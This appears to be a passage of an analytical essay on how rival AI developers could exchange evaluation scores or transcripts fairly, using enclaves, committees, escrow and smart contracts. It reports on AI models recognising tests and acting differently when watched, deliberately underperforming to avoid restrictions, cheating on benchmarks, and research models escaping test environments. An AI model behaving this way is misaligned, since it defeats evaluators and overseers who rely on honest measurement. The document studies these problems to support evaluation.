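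Alpha could borrow a solution from Li and colleagues, who set aside 20% of their transcripts, tried every combination of up to five wordings from a list of 20, and kept the best combination for each model. Alpha could set aside 100 of its 500 questions and have an agreed program try 20 ways of asking each one, then use the most effective way on the other 400. An enclave could run the whole search without showing Alpha the model. Beta could also be required to include a version with fewer safeguards, much as OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the final one.

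Even so, the search covers only the 20 methods that Alpha thought of, and thousands of people will try others after release. A low score therefore shows only that these 20 methods didn't work often, though a high score does show that the model can be misused.

### Testing a different model from the one in use

Two versions of a model can behave very differently even when one was developed directly from the other. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), from OpenAI, compares a version of o3 from late in its capabilities training, before any safety training, with the released model. In a test of whether the model would falsify logs, the rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. But in a test of whether it would deliberately underperform to avoid restrictions, the rate rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Beta could therefore give Alpha a genuine score for one version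 while Beta's engineers worked with another that behaved differently.

Models used only inside a company can be dangerous too. After a series of incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of a new model built for long tasks and rebuilt its safety system. Holz notes in *Who checks what AI can do?* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that research models got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Nobody outside those companies could have discovered or verified this.

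For models that are released, the best remedy is a right to rerun the test afterwards. If Beta reported 15 harmful answers and Alpha's rerun found 18, the difference would mean little, but Beta would have to explain a result of 60. Williams and colleagues check their forecasts similarly, by running the same measurements on real traffic after launch.

But Beta might have an innocent explanation, such as having changed a filter since March. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI changed system prompts and other settings. To test that explanation, Alpha would need Beta to keep the original version and run it again with the original settings, so the agreement should require this for perhaps a year.

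A rerun after release doesn't help with a model that Beta never releases. Beta can sign a statement that its staff use no stronger model than the one it tested, and Alpha can sue if this turns out to be false. But a smart contract can't check the statement, and Alpha may never find out if it's false.

### Training on the test

If Beta has seen Alpha's questions, it can train its model to refuse those 500 and little else. Test material can also reach a model by accident. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, leaked onto the web through papers, blog posts and code sites. In some cases, Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers, though no one had trained it to.

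The obvious remedy is for the recipient to write the tests and keep them sealed. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue that evaluators need privacy as well as developers, partly to keep their test questions from leaking. The double-blind pilot that Isaac and colleagues described gives both sides this privacy. Alpha should also cut off the model's internet access during the test, in case someone has posted similar questions online.

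Beta can still train on questions like Alpha's without seeing the originals. In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim describes developers who "teach to the test" with substitute datasets, and considers the resulting scores meaningful but very difficult to compare. Cotra (2026) similarly argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell from published alignment scores whether training just taught the models to game the benchmarks.

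Alpha could look for signs of this by mixing in questions that Beta has already seen. Suppose Beta's model gives harmful answers to 1 of 100 old questions and 30 of 400 new ones. If the two sets are about equally hard, Alpha would expect 7 or 8 harmful answers to the old questions. The gap suggests that Beta trained its model on those questions, or on close copies, and that the rate on the new ones is a better guide. But if Beta trained on a broad enough range of imitations, both rates would fall together. At some point such training stops being cheating, since a model that refuses every kind of misuse request Alpha can invent may simply be safer.

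### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects a test. Li and colleagues found that 12 models could distinguish tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.89, and that the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than their predecessors.

Williams and colleagues found an even clearer difference. They had one copy of GPT-5.2 judge whether another copy's transcripts came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for "metagaming", meaning thoughts about how someone might be grading or monitoring the model.

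| Source of the transcripts | Judged to be a test | Contained metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Tests of scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests of reward hacking (cheating to get a better score) | 100% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 29.06% |

The judge mostly relied on obvious clues, such as questions that looked like an exam. Alpha's 500 misuse questions would probably look like an exam too.

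The effect of recognising a test on a model's score is less clear. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test did not significantly change its score, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect explanations moved the score substantially in opposite directions.

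Other results, however, suggest that some models behave better when they think they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed (57% to 53%). This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice called the findings very tentative. Ivanov quotes an Anthropic system card (a safety report on a new model) that describes a more direct method, in which researchers suppressed a pattern in the model's internal activity that represented being in a test. The model's misaligned behaviour then increased moderately.

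*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), on the other hand, cites research in which models' behaviour changed little when they said they were being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that awareness of the test appeared to shape a choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for earlier models. Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices became better or worse. The true number of harmful answers could therefore be higher or lower than Beta's 15, so Alpha can't correct for test awareness by adding a few.

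One option is to reject the score if the model seems to have recognised the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment for this reason. However, a rule based only on what the model wrote would favour models that recognised the test without saying so. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, GPT-5.6 Sol was far less likely than GPT-5.5 to mention that it was being tested, but this doesn't necessarily mean that it noticed less often.

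A better remedy is to make the test look like real use. Williams and colleagues took real conversations, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the model under test write the next reply. When they did this with GPT-5.2 and its own past conversations, the judge classified only 5.12% of the results as tests, about the same as for real traffic. Alpha can't use Beta's customers' conversations, but it could use WildChat, a public collection. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private data.

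These simulations are better at measuring common problems than rare ones. Williams and colleagues point out that a disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a sample of 1 million. Few ordinary users ask for help with a cyberattack, so Alpha would still need its 500 misuse questions. It could place each question partway through a realistic conversation, then use the tools from *EvalDetectBench* to measure how easily models recognise the conversation as a test.

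Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators now need deeper access, including to a model's internals. Beta is unlikely to give a rival that access, but an enclave could run Alpha's test twice, once normally and once with the model's internal pattern that represents being tested suppressed, and report both scores. If the count rose from 15 to 40, Alpha would know not to rely on the first number. But someone has to find the right pattern in Beta's model, and only Beta can search for it freely. The other patterns that Anthropic tried had much smaller effects, so Beta could choose a weak one and send Alpha two reassuring scores.

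## Choosing a third party: evaluator, committee or blockchain

Suppose Alpha and Beta are satisfied with each other's proofs and have sent each other their encrypted goods, so only two short keys are left to swap. No series of messages between them can guarantee that they swap the keys fairly without outside help.

### Why two parties can't do it alone

Pagnia and colleagues give a short proof, which they credit to Even and Yacobi (1980). It starts by assuming a protocol in which Alpha and Beta take turns sending messages and the result is always fair. At some point, one of Beta's messages must give Alpha enough information to work out Beta's key. Beta doesn't trust Alpha, so it will send that message only if it can already work out Alpha's key. But then Beta could stop just before sending it, knowing Alpha's key while its own is still secret, so the protocol isn't fair.

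Exchanging the keys in pieces reduces the advantage of quitting early but doesn't remove it. Suppose each key is 128 bits long and the developers take turns revealing one bit. If Beta quits after receiving 88 bits and sending 87, it has 40 bits left to guess and Alpha has 41. With equal computers, Alpha would need twice as long as Beta to find the missing bits. If Beta has ten times as much computing power, Alpha would need 20 times as long.

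*Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986) proves that when two people toss a coin by exchanging messages, a cheater can bias the result in any protocol with *r* rounds by an amount at least proportional to 1/*r*. Whoever learns the result first can quit if they dislike it. If Alpha and Beta had a perfectly fair exchange, they could toss an unbiased coin by each secretly picking 0 or 1, swapping picks, and counting a match as heads. Cleve's result rules this out, so perfectly fair exchange between two parties is impossible too, although more rounds make the exchange less unfair.

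Cleve's limit applies when at least half of the participants may be dishonest, which includes any two-party exchange where one party may cheat. Some protocols withstand a dishonest minority, so adding honest outsiders can help. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that fair exchange requires a participant that everyone can identify and trust in advance, even if the network delivers every message on time.

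### A third party that acts only in disputes

The outsider doesn't have to handle every trade. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner (1998), in *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, designed a protocol in which the third party acts only if someone cheats or a computer crashes. They wrote it mainly for signed items such as electronic cheques and airline tickets, but it also works for the keys to encrypted data. For Alpha and Beta it would go like this:

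1. Each developer sends the other a value that fixes its key without revealing it.
2. Alpha encrypts its key so that only the third party can open it. It sends this copy to Beta and proves that the right key is inside.
3. Beta does the same for Alpha.
4. Alpha sends its key directly to Beta.
5. Beta sends its key directly to Alpha.

If Beta quits after step 4, Alpha takes the copy it got in step 3 to the third party, which opens it. If Beta quits after step 2, Alpha has no copy to open, but it can ask the third party to cancel the trade. The third party will then refuse to open Alpha's key for Beta. If Beta has already got Alpha's key from the third party, it had to hand over its own key in return, and the third party passes that key on to Alpha. The third party keeps a record of each request, so it can't cancel a trade for one developer and complete it for the other.

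The proof in step 2 is a game of 40 rounds. In each round, Alpha picks a random number and encrypts it for the third party. Beta then randomly asks Alpha either to reveal the number and show that it was encrypted correctly, or to reveal the sum of the number and Alpha's key. Neither answer gives Beta the key, but the third party can decrypt the number and subtract it from the sum to get the key. A dishonest Alpha could prepare for either request but not both, so it would have to guess all 40 of Beta's choices, with about a one in a trillion chance of success. The whole proof takes about 4 kilobytes.

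Alpha also never has to wait for a deadline, because either developer can end the trade by contacting the third party. This is useful when a score will be worth much less after release day. Earlier optimistic protocols used time limits, which kept an honest party waiting if they were long and exposed it to cheating if they were short.

Asokan and colleagues assume that the third party is honest and eventually answers. Their proof also covers only the key, so Alpha could receive a valid key to 1,000 worthless transcripts. Somebody else could check the transcripts, since Pagnia and colleagues point out that the party that validates the goods needn't be the one that exchanges them. Separating these roles makes it easier to choose a third party, because few institutions are good at both.

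The validator should be wary of running a checking program that one of the developers wrote. Pagnia and colleagues describe a program that sends the goods to its author and then reports that they failed the check. If Alpha wrote such a program, it would get Beta's transcripts and the trade would be cancelled. The validator can avoid this by offering only standard checks, or by running each developer's program in a sandbox with no outside connection.

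### The candidates

Pagnia and colleagues single out two qualities that a third party needs. The developers must be able to trust it to follow the protocol, and it must be available when they need it. Evaluators, committees and blockchains differ in how well they meet both requirements.

| Candidate | Information it gets | What it can enforce | Who could pressure or corrupt it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
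| Independent evaluator | Whatever the developers agree to show | Withholding keys, publishing findings | Developers that pay it, give it access or hire its staff | It favours one developer or loses its access |
| Government institute | Whatever the developers show or the law requires | Legal orders, if it has the powers | Its own government | Politics delays or blocks the trade |
| Escrow agent backed by courts | Keys, but not necessarily the goods | Release of keys and money, then damages in court | Its employees, hackers, one of the developers | Someone leaks a key, and the court can only award money |
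| Threshold committee | A share of each key per member | Release of keys, if enough members agree | Anyone who can win over enough members | Members collude, disagree or don't answer |
| Public blockchain | Only what someone posts, usually in public | Payment or loss of deposits | The operators who add new blocks | Messages arrive late, the code has a mistake or someone reports false facts |
| Ledger run by the developers | What the members post | Loss of deposits, if enough members cooperate | The members themselves | Rivals outvote or block one another |
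| Enclave | All the goods, hidden from outsiders | Release by a fixed program | Whoever holds the machine, or the chip maker | The host breaks into it or disconnects it |

### Evaluators and their independence

An experienced evaluator such as METR could read Beta's 1,000 transcripts and judge their quality, which an escrow agent or a blockchain can't do. However, the evaluator has to see the secrets first, and its access depends on the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised in September.

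Until at least 5 October, the companies demanded strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to Stan's account of the Reuters report. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports, though it usually removes secret details, and evaluators may say when the cuts are large.

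A different proposal in those talks matters more for Alpha and Beta. The companies feared that evaluators working inside them might take secrets to rivals, and Reuters reported that they were discussing a ban on evaluators working at two labs at once. A go-between has to work with both Alpha and Beta, so under such a ban the evaluators who knew their models best could not judge the trade. An evaluation organisation could use a separate team for each company, but then nobody would see both sets of transcripts, and it would be harder to tell whether they were of similar value.

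An evaluator's usual duty to publish could also conflict with its role as go-between. If METR found a serious danger in Beta's transcripts, it might want to warn the public, even though Beta had agreed to show the transcripts only to Alpha. The developers would have to settle this in advance.

Critics have also questioned whether the evaluators are independent. In September, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which covers evaluators who work inside AI companies. It rules out ownership by the companies, other significant business with them, and payment that depends on the findings. Bak-Coleman (2026) replied in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the forum's own members are closely tied to the industry through donors and staff. A follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation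 Pt. 2*, found gaps in the forum's longer standard. The standard overlooks recent jobs and pending job offers. It requires evaluators to disclose that a competitor owns part of them, but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. This last gap is especially serious in a trade between rivals, because Beta could end up controlling the organisation that judges Alpha's goods.

METR has received much of the criticism. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong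 social ties to employees of AI companies". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes this and argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

None of this shows that METR has ever favoured anyone. In a trade, ties to the industry matter less than closer ties to one of the two developers. Alpha and Beta could reduce the risk of favouritism by paying the evaluator equal, non-refundable fees in advance and agreeing not to hire its staff for a year or two.

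SE Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This is a serious weakness in a regulator but matters less in a go-between. Once METR held both keys, it could finish the swap without power over either company, because Alpha could cut off METR's access but couldn't take back the key it had handed over.

It would need such power to make either company act on what it learned. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) looked at 179 cases where outside evaluators found significant risk, and identified no specific, proportionate public response from the company in 154 of them. Some companies may have fixed problems without saying so. Still, an evaluator can give Alpha an accurate report on Beta's model without being able to make Beta fix anything.

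### Government institutes

A government institute can have expert testers and access to secret information, and it doesn't rely on developers for its income, but it is subject to politics. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute before release. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models. An official gave a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

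On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) described this as a softer stance towards international safety work. The request was public knowledge for only about two weeks, but if something similar happened in the last two weeks of February, Alpha and Beta would miss their 1 March deadline and the trade would fail through no fault of the British institute.

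Governments can also interfere when their own institutes are not involved. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported in July that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If the administration barred Beta from using Alpha's model, the developers could not trade 10 million tokens each, whichever third party they had chosen.

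### Escrow agents and committees

A bank or law firm could hold the keys without knowing anything about AI. It wouldn't need to see the transcripts either, and under the optimistic protocol it would hear about the trade only if there was a dispute.

Courts alone would be a poor substitute for an escrow agent. Pagnia and colleagues note that lawsuits are expensive and uncertain, and that in most countries it is unclear what a court would accept as proof that someone had followed the protocol. An escrow agent that does its job gives Alpha and Beta strong fairness. They need a court only if the agent cheats, and a law firm acting as the agent has a lot to lose by cheating.

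An employee of the third party may have much less to lose than the third party itself. A stolen key is useless to anyone without the encrypted transcripts, but Beta has them, so it could get everything it wanted from Alpha by bribing one employee for the key.

A threshold committee is harder to corrupt than a single evaluator. Alpha and Beta could divide each key among five members so that any three can rebuild it but any two learn nothing about it. Beta would then have to bribe three people instead of one. The members could come from different kinds of organisation, such as a university, an auditor and a bank, so that no one employer or government could give orders to three of them.

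But the members must also agree on whether a trade has been cancelled. According to *Optimistic Fair Exchange with Multiple Arbiters* (2010), optimistic exchange can't work in any meaningful way with several arbiters who don't communicate. Without communication, Alpha can cheat by corrupting one member instead of three. Suppose it bribes member 3, tells members 1 and 2 that it is cancelling, and asks members 4 and 5 for their shares of Beta's key. Member 3 also gives Alpha a share, but ignores Beta. Alpha now has three shares and can read Beta's transcripts. Beta can get only two shares of Alpha's key, from members 4 and 5, so it can't read Alpha's transcripts.

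The members can prevent this by agreeing on a single outcome before anyone releases a share, but they then have to be reachable. If Alpha has sent its key, Beta has gone silent and three of the five members don't answer, Alpha is stuck. Requiring four shares instead of three would make theft harder, but two missing members could then block a release.

### What a blockchain assumes

A smart contract can't keep either key secret, so in this trade it would mainly hold deposits and determine who loses them. Even this role depends on several assumptions.

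The contract can act on a message only after a block producer, one of the operators who add batches of transactions to the blockchain, has included it. If Alpha must publish its key by noon but network congestion delays the message until one o'clock, the contract will treat Alpha as having quit and take its deposit. A longer deadline reduces this risk but makes both developers wait.

Block producers can also delay a message on purpose. *Rapidash* (Chung, Masserova and colleagues, 2025) examines the standard contract for selling a secret, the hashed time-lock contract. The buyer can take back the locked money if the seller doesn't publish the key before a deadline.

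Suppose Beta is buying Alpha's key for $1 million. To get paid, Alpha has to send the key to the block producers, and Beta can read it before it is in any block. Beta can then bribe the producers to leave out Alpha's message until the deadline, when Beta can take back the $1 million. Encrypting the key so that only Beta can read it keeps it from the public but doesn't prevent this attack. The bribes can be cheap. An earlier paper on a contract called MAD-HTLC found opportunities on Bitcoin and Ethereum to gain tens of thousands of dollars with a bribe of a few dollars.

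In Chung and colleagues' contract, Beta also chooses a secret number at the start. To request a refund after the deadline, Beta must reveal this number and then wait. During the wait, anyone who knows both Alpha's key and Beta's number can claim a small part of the money, and the contract destroys the rest. If Alpha never published its key, nobody can make this claim and Beta gets its refund. If Alpha did publish it, any block producer that saw the key can make the claim, so to get a refund Beta would have to bribe every producer that adds a block during the wait. Chung and colleagues prove that cheating is unprofitable for any group that controls less than 100% of the block-producing power.

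The proof assumes that messages reach everyone instantly, and it excludes attacks on the network and on the way the blockchain agrees on new blocks. It also leaves out motives outside the trade. For example, Beta might accept a $1 million loss to delay Alpha's launch by a month.

The contract's code must also be correct, which is hard to ensure. The MAD-HTLC paper proposed a defence against bribery that made new attacks possible. Chung and colleagues found that two of their own contracts for selling a secret, each secure alone, don't make a secure swap of two currencies when simply combined, so they had to design the swap separately. Their swap contract is only 252 lines long, so Alpha's and Beta's engineers could check every line, but it swaps coins for coins, and a contract for swapping two secret keys would need its own analysis.

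Finally, a contract needs someone to report events outside the blockchain. It can compare a key with a hash, but it can't detect that Beta's API was down for six hours or that Beta's transcripts are padded. If METR reports such facts and the contract confiscates deposits based on its reports, Alpha and Beta are trusting METR about as much as if it held the deposits itself. A contract can more easily check an attestation from an enclave, but the developers then have to trust the hardware.

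### Private ledgers and enclaves

Alpha and Beta could run their own ledger to keep their business off a public blockchain. But if each ran one computer, there would still be no third party, and Beta could stop approving new entries once it had what it wanted. They could invite four other developers to join, but all six would be competitors, and Beta might persuade some of them to help block Alpha. If they invited universities and auditors instead, they would in effect have a threshold committee with a shared record.

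An enclave could take both developers' goods and conditions, evaluate *F* and *G*, and release either both keys or neither. It carries a risk of hardware attacks, and its location also matters. If each developer runs its own enclave, the two enclaves can verify each other's programs but can communicate only through their owners' computers. Beta can't read the messages, but it can cut the connection as soon as its own enclave has given it Alpha's key, which is the last-message problem again. A single enclave at a neutral host is better, though the host could still disconnect it after it sends one key but before it sends the other.

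### Whether named companies need a blockchain

Blockchains are most useful to strangers who might take the money and disappear. Large AI developers have offices and lawyers, and a court can seize their assets. When OpenAI and Anthropic discussed testing each other's models, they negotiated an ordinary legal agreement, according to The Information. If Alpha and Beta are both American, the objection that they don't need a blockchain seems right. An escrow agent using the optimistic protocol could hold their deposits as well as a smart contract can, and unlike the contract, it could also keep their keys secret.

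The case for a blockchain is stronger when the developers are in different countries. In September 2026 Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs could review each other's models, though Curi noted that some people thought this unlikely because competition is fierce. Suppose Alpha is in San Francisco and Beta is in Shanghai. Neither would want the other's government institute as a go-between. If Beta broke the agreement, Alpha might wait years for a judgment and then struggle to collect the money in China. Pagnia and colleagues warn that being unable to take back a digital good is especially serious when the partners live under different laws. With a smart contract, Beta's deposit is already locked up, and Alpha doesn't need a court in either country to collect it.

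A bank in a third country could do much the same as a smart contract if both developers trusted it and its courts. No blockchain would help if the US or Chinese government banned the trade, because both companies would have to obey. For a trade between San Francisco and Shanghai, the best arrangement is probably for a committee with members from several countries to hold the keys. A smart contract could hold the deposits if the developers can't agree on a bank.

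## Carrying out the swap and setting the deposits

*Formalizing Cost Fairness for Two-Party Exchange Protocols using Game Theory* (2022) notes that smart-contract protocols typically exchange data for money. Alpha could use one to buy Beta's transcripts. Swapping transcripts for transcripts is harder but uses many of the same parts.

### How FairSwap sells a file

Suppose Alpha has sampled Beta's 1,000 transcripts and agrees to pay $1 million for the batch. *FairSwap* identifies the batch with a hash tree. Beta cuts the file into pieces, hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. Eight pieces give four hashes, then two, then the root. Changing any piece changes the root. Anyone who knows the root can check a piece using only the neighbouring hashes on its path up the tree. This takes three hashes for eight pieces and 20 for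 about a million.

Alpha and Beta agree on the root of the genuine batch. Eckey (2020), in *Blockchain Scalability through Secure Optimistic Protocols*, describes the rest of the sale:

1. Beta encrypts every piece of the file and every hash in the tree with a single key, and sends the result to Alpha. It gives the contract the price, a commitment to the key, and the root of a second tree built from the encrypted items.
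2. Alpha rebuilds the second tree from what it received. If the roots match, it locks $1 million in the contract.
3. Beta reveals the key to the contract, which checks it against the commitment. If Beta misses the deadline, Alpha gets its money back.
4. Alpha decrypts the items and repeats every hash. If the file is right, Alpha confirms this and the contract pays Beta. If the file is wrong, Alpha sends a short proof of misbehaviour and gets a refund.
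5. If Alpha has done neither by the deadline, Beta can claim the money.

The proof in step 4 can be short because Alpha needs to show only one mistake. Suppose Beta replaced piece 5 with junk. If Beta sent the genuine hash for pieces 5 and 6, it won't match the junk. If Beta sent a hash that does match, the error moves one level up the tree, and it can't go further than the root, which Alpha already knows. Alpha finds a step where the claimed hash doesn't match its two inputs and sends the contract all three values, along with the neighbouring hashes that show Beta committed to them. The contract decrypts the three values, hashes the inputs and confirms the mismatch. Doubling the size of the file adds only a few hashes to the proof.

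Eckey put the cost of an undisputed sale at about 0.56 euros and the cost of judging a dispute at about 1.07 euros, both at 2020 prices. A simple program encrypted about 2 megabytes per second, so if Beta's transcripts came to 20 megabytes, encrypting them would take around ten seconds.

*OptiSwap* (Eckey, Faust and Schlosser, 2019) makes the undisputed case cheaper still. Beta sends only the encrypted pieces, without the hashes. If Alpha complains, it requests individual hashes through the contract, and Beta loses if it doesn't supply them. An undisputed sale costs 101,307 gas, against 1,153,303 for FairSwap. But the FairSwap figure seems to include 1,050,000 gas for putting a new contract on the blockchain, so companies that reused an old one would pay about the same under either protocol. Disputes cost more in OptiSwap because they take several rounds. *Sponsored Fair Exchange* (Vaudenay,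 2026) lowers the worst-case cost and has sponsors cover the fees, so a cancelled trade costs the parties nothing.

These savings matter little to Alpha and Beta because their main expense would be the deposits, which may run to hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Proving the file correct before payment

In FairSwap, Alpha can check the file only after locking its money. Zero-knowledge contingent payment lets Alpha do the check first. Beta sends the encrypted file with a zero-knowledge proof that the file contains what Alpha asked for and that a committed key decrypts it. Alpha checks the proof and then locks the payment. The contract pays Beta only if Beta reveals the committed key, so there is nothing left to dispute.

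Making the proof is the difficult part. Eckey cites an early system in which proving a single hash of 64 bytes required sending 3 megabytes of extra data. Some of these proof systems also need someone to generate shared starting values. In an early version that sold solutions to Sudoku puzzles, the buyer generated them, and researchers showed that a dishonest buyer could choose values that made the proof reveal whether a particular square held a particular number. If Beta sold transcripts this way, it shouldn't let Alpha generate the starting values alone.

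Fair Data Exchange, from Tas, Seres and colleagues (2024), uses a proof built for this purpose. The blockchain carries only three signatures and two keys, regardless of file size. *New paper alert*, by the same researchers, puts the cost on Ethereum at under $10 for the seller and under $1 for the buyer.

*Fair Data Exchange at Near-Plaintext Efficiency* (Khabbazian, 2025) reports that the first version took over 40 seconds to make a proof for 128 kilobytes. At that rate, 20 megabytes of transcripts would take nearly two hours. The encrypted file was also 10 to 50 times as large as the original. Khabbazian's version scrambles the whole file with a fast method and uses the first version's slow encryption only on a random sample. It first adds redundancy to the file so that Alpha can repair the few bad pieces a sample might miss.

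*Efficient Fair Data Exchange without In-Circuit Public-Key Operations* (Kim, Kim and Oh, 2026) removed the slow encryption from the sample too. This cut the seller's computing time for a 2-megabyte file from 179.6 seconds to 2.75 seconds, and the encrypted file is about 1.1 times the size of the original. Speed is therefore no longer a serious obstacle to selling a batch of transcripts.

### Why two sales don't make a swap

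Alpha and Beta could try to build a swap out of two sales, in which each pays the other $10 million for its key. If both deliver, the payments cancel out. But Beta can do this instead:

1. Alpha and Beta send each other their encrypted transcripts, with proofs that the committed keys open them.
2. Each locks $10 million in the contract, which gives them until noon to reveal their keys.
3. At 11:40, Alpha sends its key through the contract, encrypted so that only Beta can read it.
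4. Beta opens Alpha's transcripts and reads them.
5. Beta does nothing more. At noon, the contract pays Beta's $10 million to Alpha and returns Alpha's own $10 million.

Alpha now has an extra $10 million and a file it can't read. Beta has in effect bought Alpha's transcripts for $10 million, although Alpha never agreed to sell them at that price. The contract followed its rules and can't put any more pressure on Beta. It can't publish Beta's key because the key was never stored in it.

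Setting the same deadline for both keys doesn't solve this, because Beta can wait until it sees Alpha's message. If Alpha waits too, the deadline passes and the trade fails.

People who swap one cryptocurrency for another can avoid the problem. In the standard design that Chung and colleagues describe, two contracts each hold one party's coins, and the same secret unlocks both. When Alpha uses the secret to take Beta's coins, the secret becomes public, and Beta uses it to take Alpha's. But Alpha and Beta can't lock two files with the same secret, because if Alpha knew it, Alpha could open Beta's file on its own computer without revealing the secret to Beta.

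*JugglingSwap* (Shlomovits and Leiba, 2020) compares transferring a coin to "cut" and handing over a secret key to "copy". A contract can enforce the transfer of a coin because the blockchain records who owns it. But it can't undo the copying of a key, so once Beta has Alpha's key, the contract can only charge Beta for it.

### Three possible repairs

The simplest fix is a larger deposit. If Beta values Alpha's transcripts at $100 million, it would profit from taking them and quitting if that meant forfeiting a $10 million deposit, but not a $150 million one. Beta could still choose to quit and forfeit the larger deposit, though. Setting the amount also requires guessing how much Beta would gain, which only Beta knows.

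Alternatively, the developers could swap the goods in small parts. In *FileBounty*, Janin, Qin and colleagues (2020) designed a sale in which the seller sends a file in chunks and the buyer signs a receipt for each one. Both lock deposits, and the contract treats anyone who stays silent for 24 hours as having misbehaved. They show that each party does best financially by behaving honestly at every stage.

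In a swap done this way, Alpha would send ten transcripts, Beta would send ten back, and they would repeat this 100 times. If either quit, it would be at most ten transcripts ahead. Suppose the whole batch is worth $100 million to Beta and every transcript is worth the same. Beta could then gain only $1 million by quitting, so a much smaller deposit would be enough.

Real transcripts differ widely in value, though. If all the value lies in 20 new attacks worth $5 million each, a batch containing three of them puts $15 million at risk. Beta could also save its best transcripts for the end and quit before sending them. To prevent this, the developers should choose the order at random after both have committed to their files.

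Khabbazian points out that FileBounty assumes part of a file is worth a proportional part of the price. Transcripts roughly fit this assumption because Alpha can read each one by itself, but a score does not. If Beta mainly wants to know whether Alpha's model fails more than 5% of the time, the first yes-or-no answer is worth almost as much as the exact score. Shlomovits and Leiba's protocol splits the secret key instead of the file, but this still favours the developer with more computing power.

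The third repair is to give both keys to a threshold committee or an enclave, which releases neither until it has both. This is the only one of the three that stops Beta from reading a score without giving one up. The trade then depends on the key holder, so the choice of key holder matters more than the size of the deposit. This repair is the best option for a score. If the developers can't agree on a key holder, small batches are a reasonable second choice for transcripts.

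### The score swap from start to finish

An enclave at a neutral host could run both tests, and a committee of five could control when Alpha and Beta can read the results. The developers would need to trust the host and the committee only partly, because the committee never sees the models or the questions, and the host can't complete the trade for only one side.

After the enclave runs the tests and checks both conditions, it puts the two scores in one file and encrypts them with a new key. It splits this key into five shares, any three of which can rebuild it. It then encrypts each share so that only one committee member can open it, and adds all five to the file. Both developers receive the same file, with an attestation that the agreed program made it.

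| By noon on | What happens | What each developer has | If it doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Both post the hashes of their tests and conditions and lock their deposits | Nothing new | The contract refunds any deposit |
| 1 March | The enclave runs the tests and sends both developers the encrypted file | A file it can't read | The contract cancels the trade |
| 2 March | Each developer posts the hash of the file it received | The same unreadable file | The contract cancels the trade, and the committee never opens its shares |
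| 3 March | Committee members send their shares to both developers | Both scores, 37 and 15 | Each developer asks the other members, since any three shares are enough |
| 10 March | The contract returns the deposits that cover delays | Both scores | The contract holds the money until someone settles the dispute |

The hashes posted on 2 March make the trade atomic. The committee members open their shares if and only if the contract has received two matching hashes by noon. If the host sends the file to Beta but disconnects before sending it to Alpha, Alpha can't post a hash, so the trade fails and Beta can't open the file it received.

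Suppose instead that both hashes arrive and Beta bribes two members to ignore Alpha. The other three send their shares to both developers, so Alpha can still read the scores. All the members also take the outcome from the same public record, so Alpha can't tell two of them that the trade is off and the others that it is on. A smart contract is well suited to providing this record because it doesn't have to keep anything secret to do so.

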